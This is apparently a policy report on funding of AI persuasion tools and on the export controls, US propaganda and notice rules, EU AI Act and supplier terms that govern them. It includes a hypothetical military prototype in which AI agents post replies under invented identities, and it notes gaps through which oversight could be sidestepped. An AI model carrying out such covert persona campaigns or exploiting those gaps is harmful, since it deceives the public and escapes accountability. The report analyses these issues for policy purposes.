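The clearest public example of government money spent on making models more persuasive is AISI's share of the funding for the *Science* study, which was meant to expose the danger. No American military contract is as clear an example. GoLaxy may have done such work for a Chinese state customer, but the leaked files do not establish it.

### A trillion dollars against a few million

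WPP Media's *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast* (2026) puts global advertising revenue at $1.3 trillion for the year, excluding American political advertising. Very few government budget lines name influence research. HigherGov's *Defense Military Deception Program Office (DMDPO)* shows one, a Pentagon programme for research on "sensitive messaging", which received between about $0.8 million and $1.1 million a year from 2014 to 2022. The nine-year total was $8.6 million, which is about what global advertising earns in three and a half minutes at the 2026 rate.

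The comparison is misleading, however. Most advertising revenue pays for space and time, such as a shoe company's slot during a football match, which reaches an audience but produces no new knowledge about persuasion. The Pentagon line covers only research and related studies, and excludes the much larger sums that the military spends on running campaigns.

The Peraton order, the largest known influence order, is more comparable to advertising because it also covers staff and the work of reaching people. The government has committed roughly $170 million a year to it, while advertisers spend about 7,500 times as much. Companies could therefore match the order's annual cost by spending one dollar in every 7,500 of advertising revenue on persuasion research.

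The platforms almost certainly spend more than that, but how much more is unclear. Their published research budgets would be a fairer comparison than their revenue, but they also cover data centres, phones and headsets, and the companies do not say how much they spend on making messages more persuasive. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon take 57.6 percent of advertising revenue outside China, so these three companies can pay for research that most advertisers could not.

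Some of the money spent on media space does pay for technology. OpenAI introduced advertisements partly to cover the cost of developing its models, and WPP Media expects advertising to be the main way companies make AI services affordable to the public. A shoe company that buys an advertisement in ChatGPT therefore helps fund the next general model, which a military can later use for propaganda.

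The government's side of the comparison has larger gaps. The "sensitive messaging" budget line has been zero since 2023, but its official description still lists work planned for 2024. The programme may have stopped, or its money may have moved somewhere harder to find. These figures exclude classified programmes and software that units buy out of their operating budgets. The public record does not show how much of General Dynamics IT's influence contract is for software. For China and Russia, not even a partial total is available.

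Companies may spend almost nothing on some narrow problems, such as creating fake identities that survive an investigation. Secret government spending could rival commercial spending on those problems, though it could not plausibly rival the whole advertising market.

### Whether defence research money attracts private money

A small government budget could still have a large effect if it led companies to spend more of their own money. It could also lead them to spend less, for example if government projects hired engineers who would otherwise have worked on commercial products. *The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) tests which happens, using data on 26 industries in 26 wealthy countries from 1987 to 2009.

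They could not simply compare industries that got more government money with those that got less. A government may favour an industry because it is thriving or because it is in trouble, and either would distort the result. So they looked for changes in funding that had nothing to do with an industry's prospects. Defence research budgets fell after the Cold War and rose in several countries after the attacks of September 2001. The economists combined each country's total defence research budget with the share that each industry would normally receive, which let them predict how much an industry's funding would change for political reasons alone. They then measured what happened to private research the following year. Their preferred estimate was:

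percentage change in private research ≈ 0.52 × percentage change in government-funded research

A 10 percent rise in government research funding led companies to spend about 5 percent more of their own money on research. In American aerospace, $3.03 billion of defence research in 2002 brought in an estimated $1.95 billion of private research, or 64 cents per dollar. In French data, government money also attracted private money. *The intellectual spoils of war* (Van Reenen, Steinwender and Moretti, 2023), the published version, kept the estimate at 5 to 6 percent.

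This supports the acceleration argument in general, since defence research can lead to more research overall. But it applies poorly to most influence spending, because the economists found that defence purchases involving no research did not have the same effect. The Peraton order mostly buys services, and units that subscribe to commercial software are not paying for research either.

The percentages also give implausible results when the government's share is tiny. If governments spent $10 million a year on AI persuasion research and companies spent $10 billion on AI research, then by the formula, another $1 million from governments would lead companies to spend an extra $520 million. The aerospace ratio is a safer guide. At 64 cents of private research per government dollar, the roughly $50 million that DARPA spent on SMISC would have attracted about $32 million.

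Aerospace and AI also have different customers. Defence ministries have long been among the main buyers of aircraft, so a company that learns what they want has good reason to invest. These ministries are minor customers for language models. The trade most like aerospace is in tools that hide an operator's identity, which Ntrepid and its rivals sell largely to governments. Costs shared between government and commercial work can matter in that trade too, just as secret contracts once paid for polling interviewers whom commercial clients could also use.

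Moretti and colleagues found that government research money in one country also raised private research in the same industry abroad, which should worry supporters of an arms race. Nobody has tested whether this holds for influence technology. If it does, American spending could lead Chinese suppliers to invest more, even without theft or leaks.

### Sooner, more dangerous or more widespread

Commercial money has sped up the development of persuasive AI far more than state money has. Companies paid for the general models, Meta had trained one using clicks by early 2024, and an ordinary update to GPT-4o increased persuasive power more than a deliberate attempt to make commercial models more persuasive. Cancelling every known influence contract would probably have delayed none of this. State money may have sped up some tools for running and hiding fake identities by a few years, but those tools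 help a persuader avoid detection rather than change minds.

There is a stronger case that state demand makes the technology more dangerous. Governments have asked for software to suppress dissent and target critics, which few lawful companies would buy. Yet several of their requests would do little to raise persuasive power. Detailed profiles added less than half a point in the *Science* experiments, and a model that has to write at human speed to pass as a person loses its main advantage. The danger comes more from whom a government would target and what it would conceal. There is also little proof that suppliers have delivered these features, so the case against state demand rests mostly on what officials wanted. Companies also have dangerous incentives, as the experiment with hidden sponsors showed.

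Commercial money is also the main reason these abilities are spreading. Meta and Chinese firms released open models, and anyone with a modest budget can now train one to persuade. Governments have helped a little by keeping the makers of identity-hiding software in business and by funding public research such as AISI's. But wide access does not necessarily spread power widely. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if every side in an argument uses the same few models, the companies that control them can influence the outcome by deciding what the models will argue for. Open models weaken that control, but they also leave no supplier able to refuse service to a user.

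## What export controls cover

Governments usually use export controls to stop companies from selling dangerous technology abroad. The controls cover software and technical knowledge as well as physical goods, so a company may need permission to email a program to a foreign customer, just as it would to ship rifles. Governments first wrote these rules for weapons and the machines that make them, and have since added hacking tools, surveillance systems and advanced computer chips.

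Most export controls start with a list of products. According to the UK Government (2018), a product needs an export licence if it appears on one of several lists, most of which come from international agreements. Officials then consider conditions inside the buyer's country, its respect for international law and the risk that someone will pass the goods on.

Catch-all rules cover unlisted products if the exporter knows, or the government says, that a particular user or purpose is off limits. The American Entity List works similarly, naming foreign organisations that suppliers may not serve without a licence. In October 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 26 organisations and three addresses, most of them in China, as the University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025) reported.

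A company that wants to sell persona software to a foreign interior ministry first checks whether any export control list describes the software. If none does, the sale is legal unless the ministry or its planned use of the software falls under a catch-all rule. The lists usually don't mention influence tools, so whether a company can legally sell them usually depends on the buyer and the planned use.

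### The Wassenaar lists

The broadest international lists come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that includes the United States, Britain and Russia but not China. It is not a treaty, and each member has to put the lists into its own law. The European Commission's *EU list of dual use items* (2025) puts the Wassenaar lists into EU law, along with those of three other groups.

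Wassenaar sorts dual-use technology into categories such as electronics, computers, telecommunications and sensors, but it has no category for influence. The closest entries cover tools for hacking and for monitoring networks, which members added in 2013.

The hacking entry controls systems that create, deliver or command "intrusion software". This is software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and then to extract or change data or make the device run instructions from outside. A program that runs 500 fake people does none of this if it only posts messages. But a supplier that met US Special Operations Command's request for a way to take over household devices would probably need a licence to export the result.

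The network entry covers equipment that works on a very large network, such as a country's internet backbone. The equipment must also extract and index what people send, search for particular individuals and map their relationships. An audience model may also map relationships, but it usually works from public posts or purchased data. The entry also exempts systems specially designed for marketing.

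Some persona software could fall under export controls, though only incidentally, because it uses strong encryption, which an operator might need to hide a connection. Wassenaar has a separate entry for products with strong encryption, but the entry has many exceptions, and a licence officer applying it would examine the encryption rather than the fake people.

Wassenaar's separate munitions list is more likely to apply. It includes software specially designed for military use that either simulates military operations or supports command and intelligence work. A model of a foreign society built to rehearse an army's campaigns might qualify, but the same model built for consumer marketing would not, even if an army later bought a copy.

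Wassenaar also exempts software in the public domain, so no one needs a licence to download an open language model or the code that the Illinois team published from its DARPA-funded work.

### The European rule on cyber-surveillance

The European Union went further in Regulation 2021/821, which defines cyber-surveillance items as dual-use products specially designed for the covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunications systems. An exporter may need a licence for such an item even if it isn't on a control list. WorldECR's *BAFA* (2021), an account of German official guidance, explains that this depends on whether the buyer may use the item for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law.

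Licensing officials have traditionally focused on what a product can do and on military risks. The scholarly article *Export control of cybersurveillance items in the new dual-use regulation* describes the European rule as departing from this approach by making human rights an important factor for a flexible range of technologies. The United States has no equivalent catch-all for surveillance products, according to Akin Gump's *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items*.

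An audience model could fall under the European rule if its maker designed it to profile named dissidents without their knowledge. Software that only divides a population into broad groups would be harder to describe as surveillance of people. The European Union (2021) also stated in the regulation's preamble that items used for purely commercial purposes, including marketing, generally do not carry the relevant risks. A supplier could therefore try to present its product as marketing software, but that would be a weak defence if it knew its customer was a secret police force.

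The definition leaves out a serious form of abuse, in which a government could use fake accounts to bury a critic's posts under thousands of hostile replies. That may well be internal repression, but software that only writes and posts replies doesn't monitor anyone. Persona software is therefore more likely to need a licence for infiltrating a private forum than for flooding a public one.

The Union published guidance for exporters in October 2024. According to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute that studies arms, the guidance mainly explains when exporters should alert the licensing authority. Akin Gump notes that it has no exhaustive list of products. A company with an unusual product therefore has to investigate its customer and make a judgement, which is difficult if the customer has a reason to lie.

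### The American lists

The United States controls exports under two sets of rules. The Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover commercial and dual-use products, and the State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military products.

Under the EAR, ordinary software can usually be exported to most countries without a licence, but rules about who will use it can still block a sale. For example, an American company generally needs a licence to supply even unlisted software to Chinese military intelligence. The EAR do not cover most published software or the results of basic research that scientists are free to publish, so they would not have stopped the *Science* team from publishing its persuasion code.

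The ITAR reach further in one respect, because they cover "defense services" as well as goods, including helping foreigners make or use listed military products and training foreign forces. Training includes military advice, and a company can need approval even if everything it teaches comes from public sources. An American contractor that taught a foreign army's psychological operations unit how to choose its audiences would therefore probably need approval, though it could give a similar course to a foreign political party without providing military training.

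The ITAR also cover classified articles that no other entry describes. If the persona software that Central Command bought was classified, exporting it would have required approval for that reason alone. The command said the blogging was classified, but that doesn't show whether the software was.

The table applies these rules to three typical products. The entries are judgements, and a licensing authority might decide differently after examining a particular product.

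| Rules | Persona software | Audience model | Language model trained to persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar dual-use list | Usually no, but perhaps for its encryption | No, unless it taps a large network | No |
| Wassenaar munitions list | Perhaps, if designed for military command or intelligence | Perhaps, if designed to simulate military operations | Only as part of such a system |
| EU cyber-surveillance rule | Perhaps, if designed to spy on closed groups | Perhaps, if designed to profile individuals covertly | Unlikely |
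| US EAR | Only for certain buyers or for its encryption | Only for certain buyers | Only for certain buyers, and not if published |
| US ITAR | If classified, or as part of training a foreign force | If classified, or as part of training a foreign force | If classified, or as part of training a foreign force |

### Model weights and rented chips

For a time, the United States seemed likely to control some language models directly. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added an entry for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The entry covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations whose developers kept the weights private, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

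This control no longer exists. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and a rule effective November 19, 2026 removed the entry (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

It would have been a poor control on persuasion anyway, because it depended on the amount of computing used and not on what the model could do. A common estimate is:

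training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's small Llama 3.1 model has 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text), which took roughly 7 × 10^23 operations. That is about 1/140 of the threshold, yet persuasion training made the model at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Meta had also published the model's weights, so the entry would not have applied to it at any size.

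The November 2026 rule deals with companies that use American chips over the internet. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

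"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, has a rating of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. If Javo's developers used similar chips, a data centre of that size could have repeated the sales agent's final training in about three hours. A Chinese company that rented far fewer chips could still train a persuasive model.

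A separate American rule, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, makes some chip exports to China conditional on the buyer screening remote users to keep out prohibited organisations. The screening may stop a military laboratory that officials have already identified, but an unlisted propaganda contractor could pass.

Neither rule uses persuasion to decide whether a licence is needed. Morrison Foerster also mentions a "commercial recommender exception" to the November rule. If this covers the systems that choose which videos and advertisements people see, the rule makes an exception for one of the commercial uses of AI closest to persuasion.

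### The claim about SCL

The claim that Britain once controlled audience research like a weapon comes from Brittany Kaiser, a former business development director at Cambridge Analytica. She told MPs in April 2018 that SCL, the firm's parent company, had needed to tell the British government before using its target audience analysis abroad (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2018).

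Kaiser said she had found documents in which Nigel Oakes, SCL's co-founder, described the method as formerly export controlled. She told the committee that this would make it "weapons grade communications tactics". She understood that the restriction had ended in 2015.

She did not name a law or a list entry, and admitted that she did not understand the details. Her account is also inconsistent. She first described a duty to report use outside the UK. When the chair asked whether SCL would have had to inform the authorities before using the method in the UK, she said Oakes had told her so. An export control would not normally restrict a company's work in its own country.

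Kaiser thought the restriction had ended because nobody renewed it. That sounds more like a licence, which expires, than an entry on a control list, which stays until the government removes it. SCL may have held a licence for a particular project and later described the whole method as controlled.

There are other innocent explanations. SCL might have thought that work it had done for the Ministry of Defence fell under the military schedule of the Export Control Order 2008, which covers software and technology as well as equipment. The UK Government's *UK strategic export controls 2025* names this order and the Export Control Act 2002 as the legal framework for export controls. British defence companies also need clearance to show classified material to foreigners, and a salesman could easily confuse this clearance with an export control.

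SCL also had a commercial reason to exaggerate, because a method that the state considers too dangerous to export sounds more powerful than a set of surveys. Kaiser herself told the MPs that a claim on the company's website about three British election campaigns was probably untrue and intended to impress a client.

Licence records could show whether the claim is true, but Britain's published statistics do not name applicants, so it remains unconfirmed. In *Developments in UK Strategic Export Controls*, the UK Parliament (2022) complained of the government's continued reluctance to engage with Parliament and the public on the subject. Even if the claim is true, it would not justify the term "weapons grade", because military lists also include items such as helmets and training equipment.

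### What spyware controls achieved

Export controls on spyware are the best available evidence of what controls on influence software might do. Both products are easy to copy, and companies sell both to governments that want to watch or silence critics. According to Privacy International's *The UK & surveillance exports*, British parliamentary committees helped bring malware such as FinFisher under the Wassenaar rules.

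FinFisher's later history is an encouraging example of enforcement. German prosecutors raided the company's offices in 2020 on suspicion that it had exported spyware without a licence. The company filed for insolvency in 2022, and in 2023 prosecutors charged four former managers over a sale to Turkey. Without a licensing rule, the sale might have been legal.

Licensing worked less well when the government approved of the seller. Israel's defence ministry licensed exports of Pegasus, the phone spyware made by NSO Group, and researchers later found it on the phones of journalists and activists. Italy gave the spyware company Hacking Team a broad export licence in 2015 and revoked it only in 2016, after leaked files revealed customers such as Sudan. A licence can even help a seller, who can tell critics that the government checked the sale.

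The United States put the Israeli spyware company NSO on its Entity List in November 2021, which made it harder for NSO to buy American technology. The listing didn't stop other companies from selling spyware, but it showed that a government can penalise a foreign supplier without its home government's help.

The spyware rules also alarmed computer security workers, who share samples of malicious code across borders. After security researchers objected to an American draft in 2015, Wassenaar's members agreed to exempt reporting flaws and responding to attacks. The American rule did not take effect until 2022. Researchers who build simulated influence campaigns to study detection, as Olejnik and colleagues did, could face a similar problem if a government put export controls on the software without exempting their work.

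### Whether influence tools need a control

The case for a new control is strongest for companies that sell influence campaigns to foreign governments and parties. Kaiser described SCL's work in Nigeria before the 2015 presidential election, when a team spent three weeks in a hotel in Abuja. One of SCL's videos used violent images to attack the opposition candidate, Muhammadu Buhari. The committee's chair said the video's main message was that Buhari would impose sharia law, with beatings and executions. If this work had required a license, a licensing officer could have asked who was paying and whether the video might provoke violence.

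A control on software would probably have missed SCL's work in Nigeria. SCL sent staff there and made films and advertisements for newspapers, radio and social media, none of which required a special program. Kaiser also said that outside contractors had entered the opposing campaign under false pretences and obtained its documents. To reach this kind of work, a control would have to cover services, as the ITAR do for military training. It would then have to distinguish covert campaigns from ordinary political consulting.

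An export control entry could define persona software fairly precisely, as a program specially designed to run several false identities and conceal their common operator, though it would need exceptions for police work and research. A similar entry for audience models would be almost impossible to write without including much of the advertising industry.

Officials could restrict exports of language models that shift opinions by more than a set amount in an experiment. But ordinary product updates can also increase that shift, so a limit low enough to matter could soon cover every good chatbot. Nor would the limit affect open models that people have already downloaded.

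A catch-all rule would avoid some of these problems. The European Union could extend its rule on covert surveillance to covert influence, and require a licence when a supplier knows that a foreign government plans to use its tools or services for repression. Ordinary marketing would not need a licence. The rule would still depend on what suppliers knew or admitted, and some would deliberately avoid asking how their customers planned to use the technology. Adding the worst suppliers to the US Entity List could help, though they could still work with open models and with other suppliers beyond the reach of US controls.

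A worldwide agreement looks unlikely. Wassenaar decides by consensus, so Russia could block a new entry, and China is not a member. European countries and the United States could act without them, but a repressive government could buy from a Chinese supplier instead.

Even a well-written export control would not affect most of the known state demand, because American, Chinese and Russian agencies appear to have bought mostly from domestic suppliers, who need no export licence to sell to them.

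## Procurement rules, propaganda law and suppliers' terms

A US military command needs no export licence to buy influence software from an American company, but Congress limits whom the command may target and requires it to report some of what it does. The oldest limit is a ban on "publicity or propaganda" that Congress has put in its spending laws since 1951 to protect Americans from their own government. The current version covers private contractors as well as agencies, according to the advocacy group Protect Democracy (2026). A separate permanent law, reproduced in FindLaw's *Prohibition on use of funds for publicity or propaganda purposes* (2024), bars the Defense Department from paying for propaganda within the United States unless another law specifically authorises it.

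Neither law defines propaganda, so GAO, Congress's audit office, has defined it case by case. The most relevant kind here is covert propaganda, which hides the government's role from the audience. In 1987, GAO found that a State Department office had broken the ban while promoting the Reagan administration's policy in Central America. The office had helped prepare newspaper articles that appeared under outsiders' names without disclosing the government's role.

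The finding came a year after the office's director, Otto Reich, had left. GAO could not have stopped the campaign anyway, because it can investigate and publish an opinion but can't punish anyone. An agency that spends money against Congress's wishes may also break the Antideficiency Act. The act allows penalties ranging from removal to criminal prosecution, as Protect Democracy points out, but prosecutions are practically unheard of.

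The Smith-Mundt Act of 1948 is better known than either ban, but it restrains the military less than many people think. It dealt with the State Department and government broadcasters rather than the Pentagon, and since 2013 it has let Americans receive the broadcasters' material on request.

### Notice of secret campaigns

In December 2022, Congress barred the Pentagon from using its funds for any clandestine military information support operation (MISO) designed to influence American politics, policies or media, or the opinions of "United States persons". The rule is section 398 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, and its wording is close to an older limit on the CIA's covert actions.

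Under the same section, the Pentagon must write to the congressional defence committees within 48 hours after a command carries out a new MISO plan or changes the scope of an existing one. The notice must describe the plan's aims, audience, tactics, staff, cost and expected duration. If this rule had existed in 2020, a few members of Congress would probably have learned of the campaign against China's vaccine within days, and one of them might have objected. But the first posts would already have gone out, and the committees cannot veto a plan.

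The rule might also not cover a change of software. If a command already has a plan to criticise China in the Philippines and replaces its human writers with AI agents, its lawyers could argue that the plan's scope hasn't changed. The Pentagon must send the committees an annual report on each plan's aims, audience, means of distribution and cost. The law doesn't require that report to cover tactics, so the committees might learn that a campaign had become cheaper without learning why.

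Notice also depends on the Pentagon's cooperation. A section of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would withhold a quarter of the travel budget of the defence secretary's office until the Pentagon certifies that it has handed over military orders that a 2024 law requires it to share. Members are presumably not confident that they would get the orders otherwise.

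The main restraint inside the Pentagon is the Principal Information Operations Advisor, a post Congress created in section 397 of Title 10. According to FindLaw's *Principal Information Operations Advisor* (2024), the adviser must supervise a "rigorous" process to reduce the risk that Americans will see messages meant only for foreigners. The adviser also sets standards for when the military should publicly acknowledge its operations. The under secretary for policy has held the post since October 2020.

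The adviser also oversees the strategy, staff, money and technology for this work, and RAND wants the adviser to improve cooperation and training among influence units. The adviser is therefore responsible both for limiting the risks and for making the campaigns succeed. This combination is common in government, but it makes the role closer to management than to independent oversight.

### Messages that cross borders

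No process could keep foreign messages entirely away from Americans. An advertiser can restrict a paid post to chosen countries, but readers can still share it, search for it or run it through a translator. The Spanish-language posts about China that DiResta traced drew over 56 million views. If only 1 percent of those came from the United States, where roughly 40 million people speak Spanish at home, that would be over 560,000 views.

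Section 398 permits this because its prohibition depends on what the military designed the campaign to do. If a reader in Texas sees a post meant for Bolivia, that counts as an accident, however often it happens. An official who wanted to influence Americans could exploit this by planting a story abroad and waiting for American news sites to pick it up. Proving that intent would depend on what the planners had written down.

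Automated replies make the problem harder because the software has to select whom to answer. US Special Operations Command wanted its software to target critics, and some of the best-known critics of covert American accounts are Americans, including the Stanford researchers who helped expose such accounts in 2022. Section 398 forbids secret messages meant to change those researchers' minds.

A supplier could add a filter that skips anyone who appears to be American, though it would make mistakes because usernames and stated locations are poor evidence of nationality. Collecting more data about each person would reduce those mistakes, but the military would then be collecting more data about Americans, the people the filter is meant to exclude.

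### What the pending defence bill would change

Congress revises many of these rules each year in the National Defense Authorization Act. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the fiscal 2027 bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). Congress had not finished the bill by early December.

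Most of the relevant proposals would help the military do more influence work. In June, members of the House Armed Services Committee offered amendments that would rename MISO "psychological and cognitive warfare" in the legal list of special operations activities and require the defence secretary to decide whether to call information a domain of warfare, like land or sea. Another would require Special Operations Command to brief the committee on AI that maps a population's opinions and forecasts its behaviour.

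The most important amendment for oversight would require a study of whether colonels and Navy captains could approve tactical information operations. Its sponsor, Joe Wilson, argues that leaving the decision to four-star commanders creates bottlenecks. His complaint is fair, since a reply that arrives three days late is useless. But the amendment's text also mentions the risks of escalation and harm to foreign policy, and a colonel is less likely than a four-star commander to know what American diplomats are negotiating.

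The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would require a strategy for cognitive warfare, and it has sections on reporting OTAs and notifying Congress of sensitive military operations. According to the committee's summary, the bill would write the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons and AI into law, with standards for human judgement, a list of prohibited uses and a central record of incidents. The review process could become a restraint if the list included deceiving foreign civilians. But the bill would also set up a department-wide system for using AI agents "at scale and speed", and none of these proposals would ban software that runs fake personas.

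### Rules about AI purchases

Civilian agencies must follow White House rules on buying and testing AI, but the two main memorandums, from April 2025, exclude national security systems, which would almost certainly include a program that runs a military influence campaign. The Pentagon's best-known policy on autonomy, a 2023 directive, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It deals with weapons and excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it doesn't cover software that only posts messages. The Pentagon also adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020. One requires that people be able to switch off a system that misbehaves, which would be useful if an influence agent began to provoke outrage. However, the Pentagon checks its own compliance.

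Newer policy has focused on removing obstacles. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days. Under such a clause, a supplier can't forbid a use that the law allows, including any propaganda that the law fails to prohibit.

On October 20, 2026, the Pentagon's contracting chief, John Tenaglia, told buyers how to carry out President Trump's order on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in AI. This guidance has little to do with propaganda, though it sounds the most relevant to it. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that compliance is mandatory and that Special Operations Command was among the recipients. Buyers get a form for choosing what a supplier must disclose, along with standard wording for solicitations and contracts, which they can adapt to the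 risk of each purchase.

Trump's order requires language models to answer truthfully when a user asks for facts or analysis. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. These rules protect the user. An officer who asks whether a vaccine contains pork should get an honest answer. If the officer then asks for 50 posts claiming that it does, the request isn't for factual information, and the order doesn't protect the people who read the posts. A truthful model might even be more useful for propaganda, since a planner needs accurate information about an audience to deceive it well.

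The guidance may still have a useful side effect. Buyers must get enough documentation to judge whether a model complies, and Tenaglia's office expects resellers to know less than the original developers. A command buying a persuasion tool from a start-up might therefore have to ask which model the tool runs on and how the start-up changed it. But the answers would go to the buyer, who may not object to a model trained to persuade.

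OTAs make outside scrutiny even harder. The law eases the reporting rules and lets the Pentagon keep a company's proposals and business plans secret for five years. For OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement, the Pentagon announced the company's name and the price ceiling immediately, but The Intercept had to sue to obtain documents about the terms, including the disputed clause on "minimal refusal rates" that Biddle reported.

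The case for OTAs is that ordinary contracting can take longer than the useful life of a software product. A small AI company may also refuse to work for the Pentagon if it first has to set up a special accounting system. Some members of Congress want the military to go further, and complain in one House amendment that intelligence units test promising software under OTAs and other rapid contracts but fail to spread it across the department. Neither argument justifies secrecy, and Congress could keep fast contracting while requiring the Pentagon to publish a short description of what each prototype does.

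### One prototype and its checks

Suppose Special Operations Command signs an $8 million OTA with a start-up whose AI agents run on an open language model. The agents will look for posts about China in three South-East Asian countries, write replies and post them under invented identities. The table covers the project from signing to the end of its first campaign.

| Stage | Main check | Who applies it | What it could miss |
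|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | OTA rules and "truth-seeking" documents | The command's contracting staff | Lies that an operator asks for |
| Trials on simulated people | The command's own testing | The command | Effects on real people |
| Trials on volunteers | Consent and ethics review | A research ethics board | Effects on people who never agreed to take part |
| First real campaign | Notice within 48 hours | The defence committees in Congress | New software under an existing plan |
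| Daily posting | The ban on influencing Americans, and human oversight | Commanders, lawyers and the section 397 adviser | Accidental American readers and individual bad replies |
| Afterwards | Annual report and requests for records | Congress, journalists and the public | How the software works, if the command keeps it secret |

The $8 million agreement is far below the size at which the law requires special approval for an OTA. If the command held a competition at the start and the prototype works, it can usually give the same company a production contract without another competition. The most important decision may therefore be the choice of company for the prototype, which is made when the least money is at stake and scrutiny is lowest.

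The project would also face more scrutiny over whether it reached Americans than over its effects abroad. A lawyer would ask whether the agents might reply to someone in Ohio, but nobody outside the military would necessarily ask what might happen to a reader in Manila who believed them. American diplomats might ask, since the Pentagon now requires commanders to work closely with them, but a later defense secretary could withdraw that policy.

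### The European ban and its exception

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) has banned AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It applies even if the maker didn't intend to distort behaviour. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or poverty. National authorities enforce both bans, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

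A company whose agents posed as neighbours and frightened people away from a safe vaccine would probably break the first ban, but a chatbot that openly argued for higher taxes would not. The most persuasive models in the *Science* experiments are harder to classify, because nearly a third of their claims could be wrong even though nobody had told them to deceive.

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. Member states regard national security as their own responsibility, and the act's preamble states that international law is a better framework for military AI. The exception depends on how the AI is used, so if a firm sold the same software to an army and a political consultancy, only the consultancy's copy would come under the act. The exception doesn't cover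 ordinary law enforcement by police.

The exception also limits how well the act protects Europeans from foreign armies, because it can cover an AI campaign run by another country's military against voters in Germany, for example. The Union has to rely on other tools, such as its rules for social media platforms and the sanctions it placed on Russia's Social Design Agency in 2023.

China's rules also don't cover the state's foreign propaganda, though for a different reason. Its 2023 measures on generative AI apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover software that a Chinese agency uses to address foreigners. The measures forbid false and harmful content, along with anything that threatens the Communist Party's hold on power. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video.

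The regulator also has a conflict of interest at home. The Cyberspace Administration of China enforces these rules, and GoLaxy's listed customers include two party cyberspace committees, which belong to the same system. A Chinese supplier is unlikely to refuse a party office by citing the party's own rules on false content, whereas a European company can at least challenge its regulator in an independent court.

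### What suppliers forbid

AI companies' terms sometimes cover military uses that these laws leave out. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* (2024) describes exceptions that let selected agencies use its models for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, including finding covert influence campaigns, but kept the ban on disinformation campaigns in place for those agencies. The company therefore distinguished between detecting propaganda and producing it, which American procurement law does not do. The ban would clearly cover false claims about a vaccine, but whether it would cover accurate posts attributed to invented people would depend on the rest of each contract.

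Meta's terms for its Llama models forbid disinformation, fake online engagement and passing off the model's writing as a human's. They also forbade military use until Meta made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors in November 2024. Meta can't see what someone does with a copy of Llama on a private computer, so these terms mostly restrain customers who worry about being sued.

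OpenAI can see more, because most customers use its models through its own servers. In May 2024, it closed accounts linked to covert campaigns from Russia, China and Iran, and others run by STOIC, an Israeli political marketing firm. The *New York Times* then reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had paid for STOIC's campaign, which was partly aimed at American legislators. The ministry denied it. If the report is right, an American company cut off a covert operation by an ally's elected government, and few Americans would have objected.

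Enforcement would be harder inside the Pentagon. The supplier's staff may not be able to read requests made on a classified network, so the supplier would have to rely on the model's refusals, employees with security clearances or the customer's assurances.

The companies' safety frameworks, which set out when a model becomes too dangerous to release without extra protection, differ on persuasion. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, in 2023, listed persuasion among the dangers the company would measure. The 2025 version dropped it, and OpenAI said it would instead rely on usage rules and investigations of misuse. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could be misused to change beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes situations. Anthropic's formal thresholds in 2025 concerned weapons and automated AI research.

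OpenAI's decision has some logic, because persuasive power rises gradually, with no obvious point at which a model becomes catastrophic, and the danger depends heavily on who controls the accounts. But usage rules work only if the company can enforce them against the customer, which is hardest when the customer is a military. European rules may keep companies assessing this risk. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, lists harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must assess.

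### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

As a supplier to the Pentagon, Anthropic insisted on assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label usually meant for companies that a hostile country might use for sabotage or spying.

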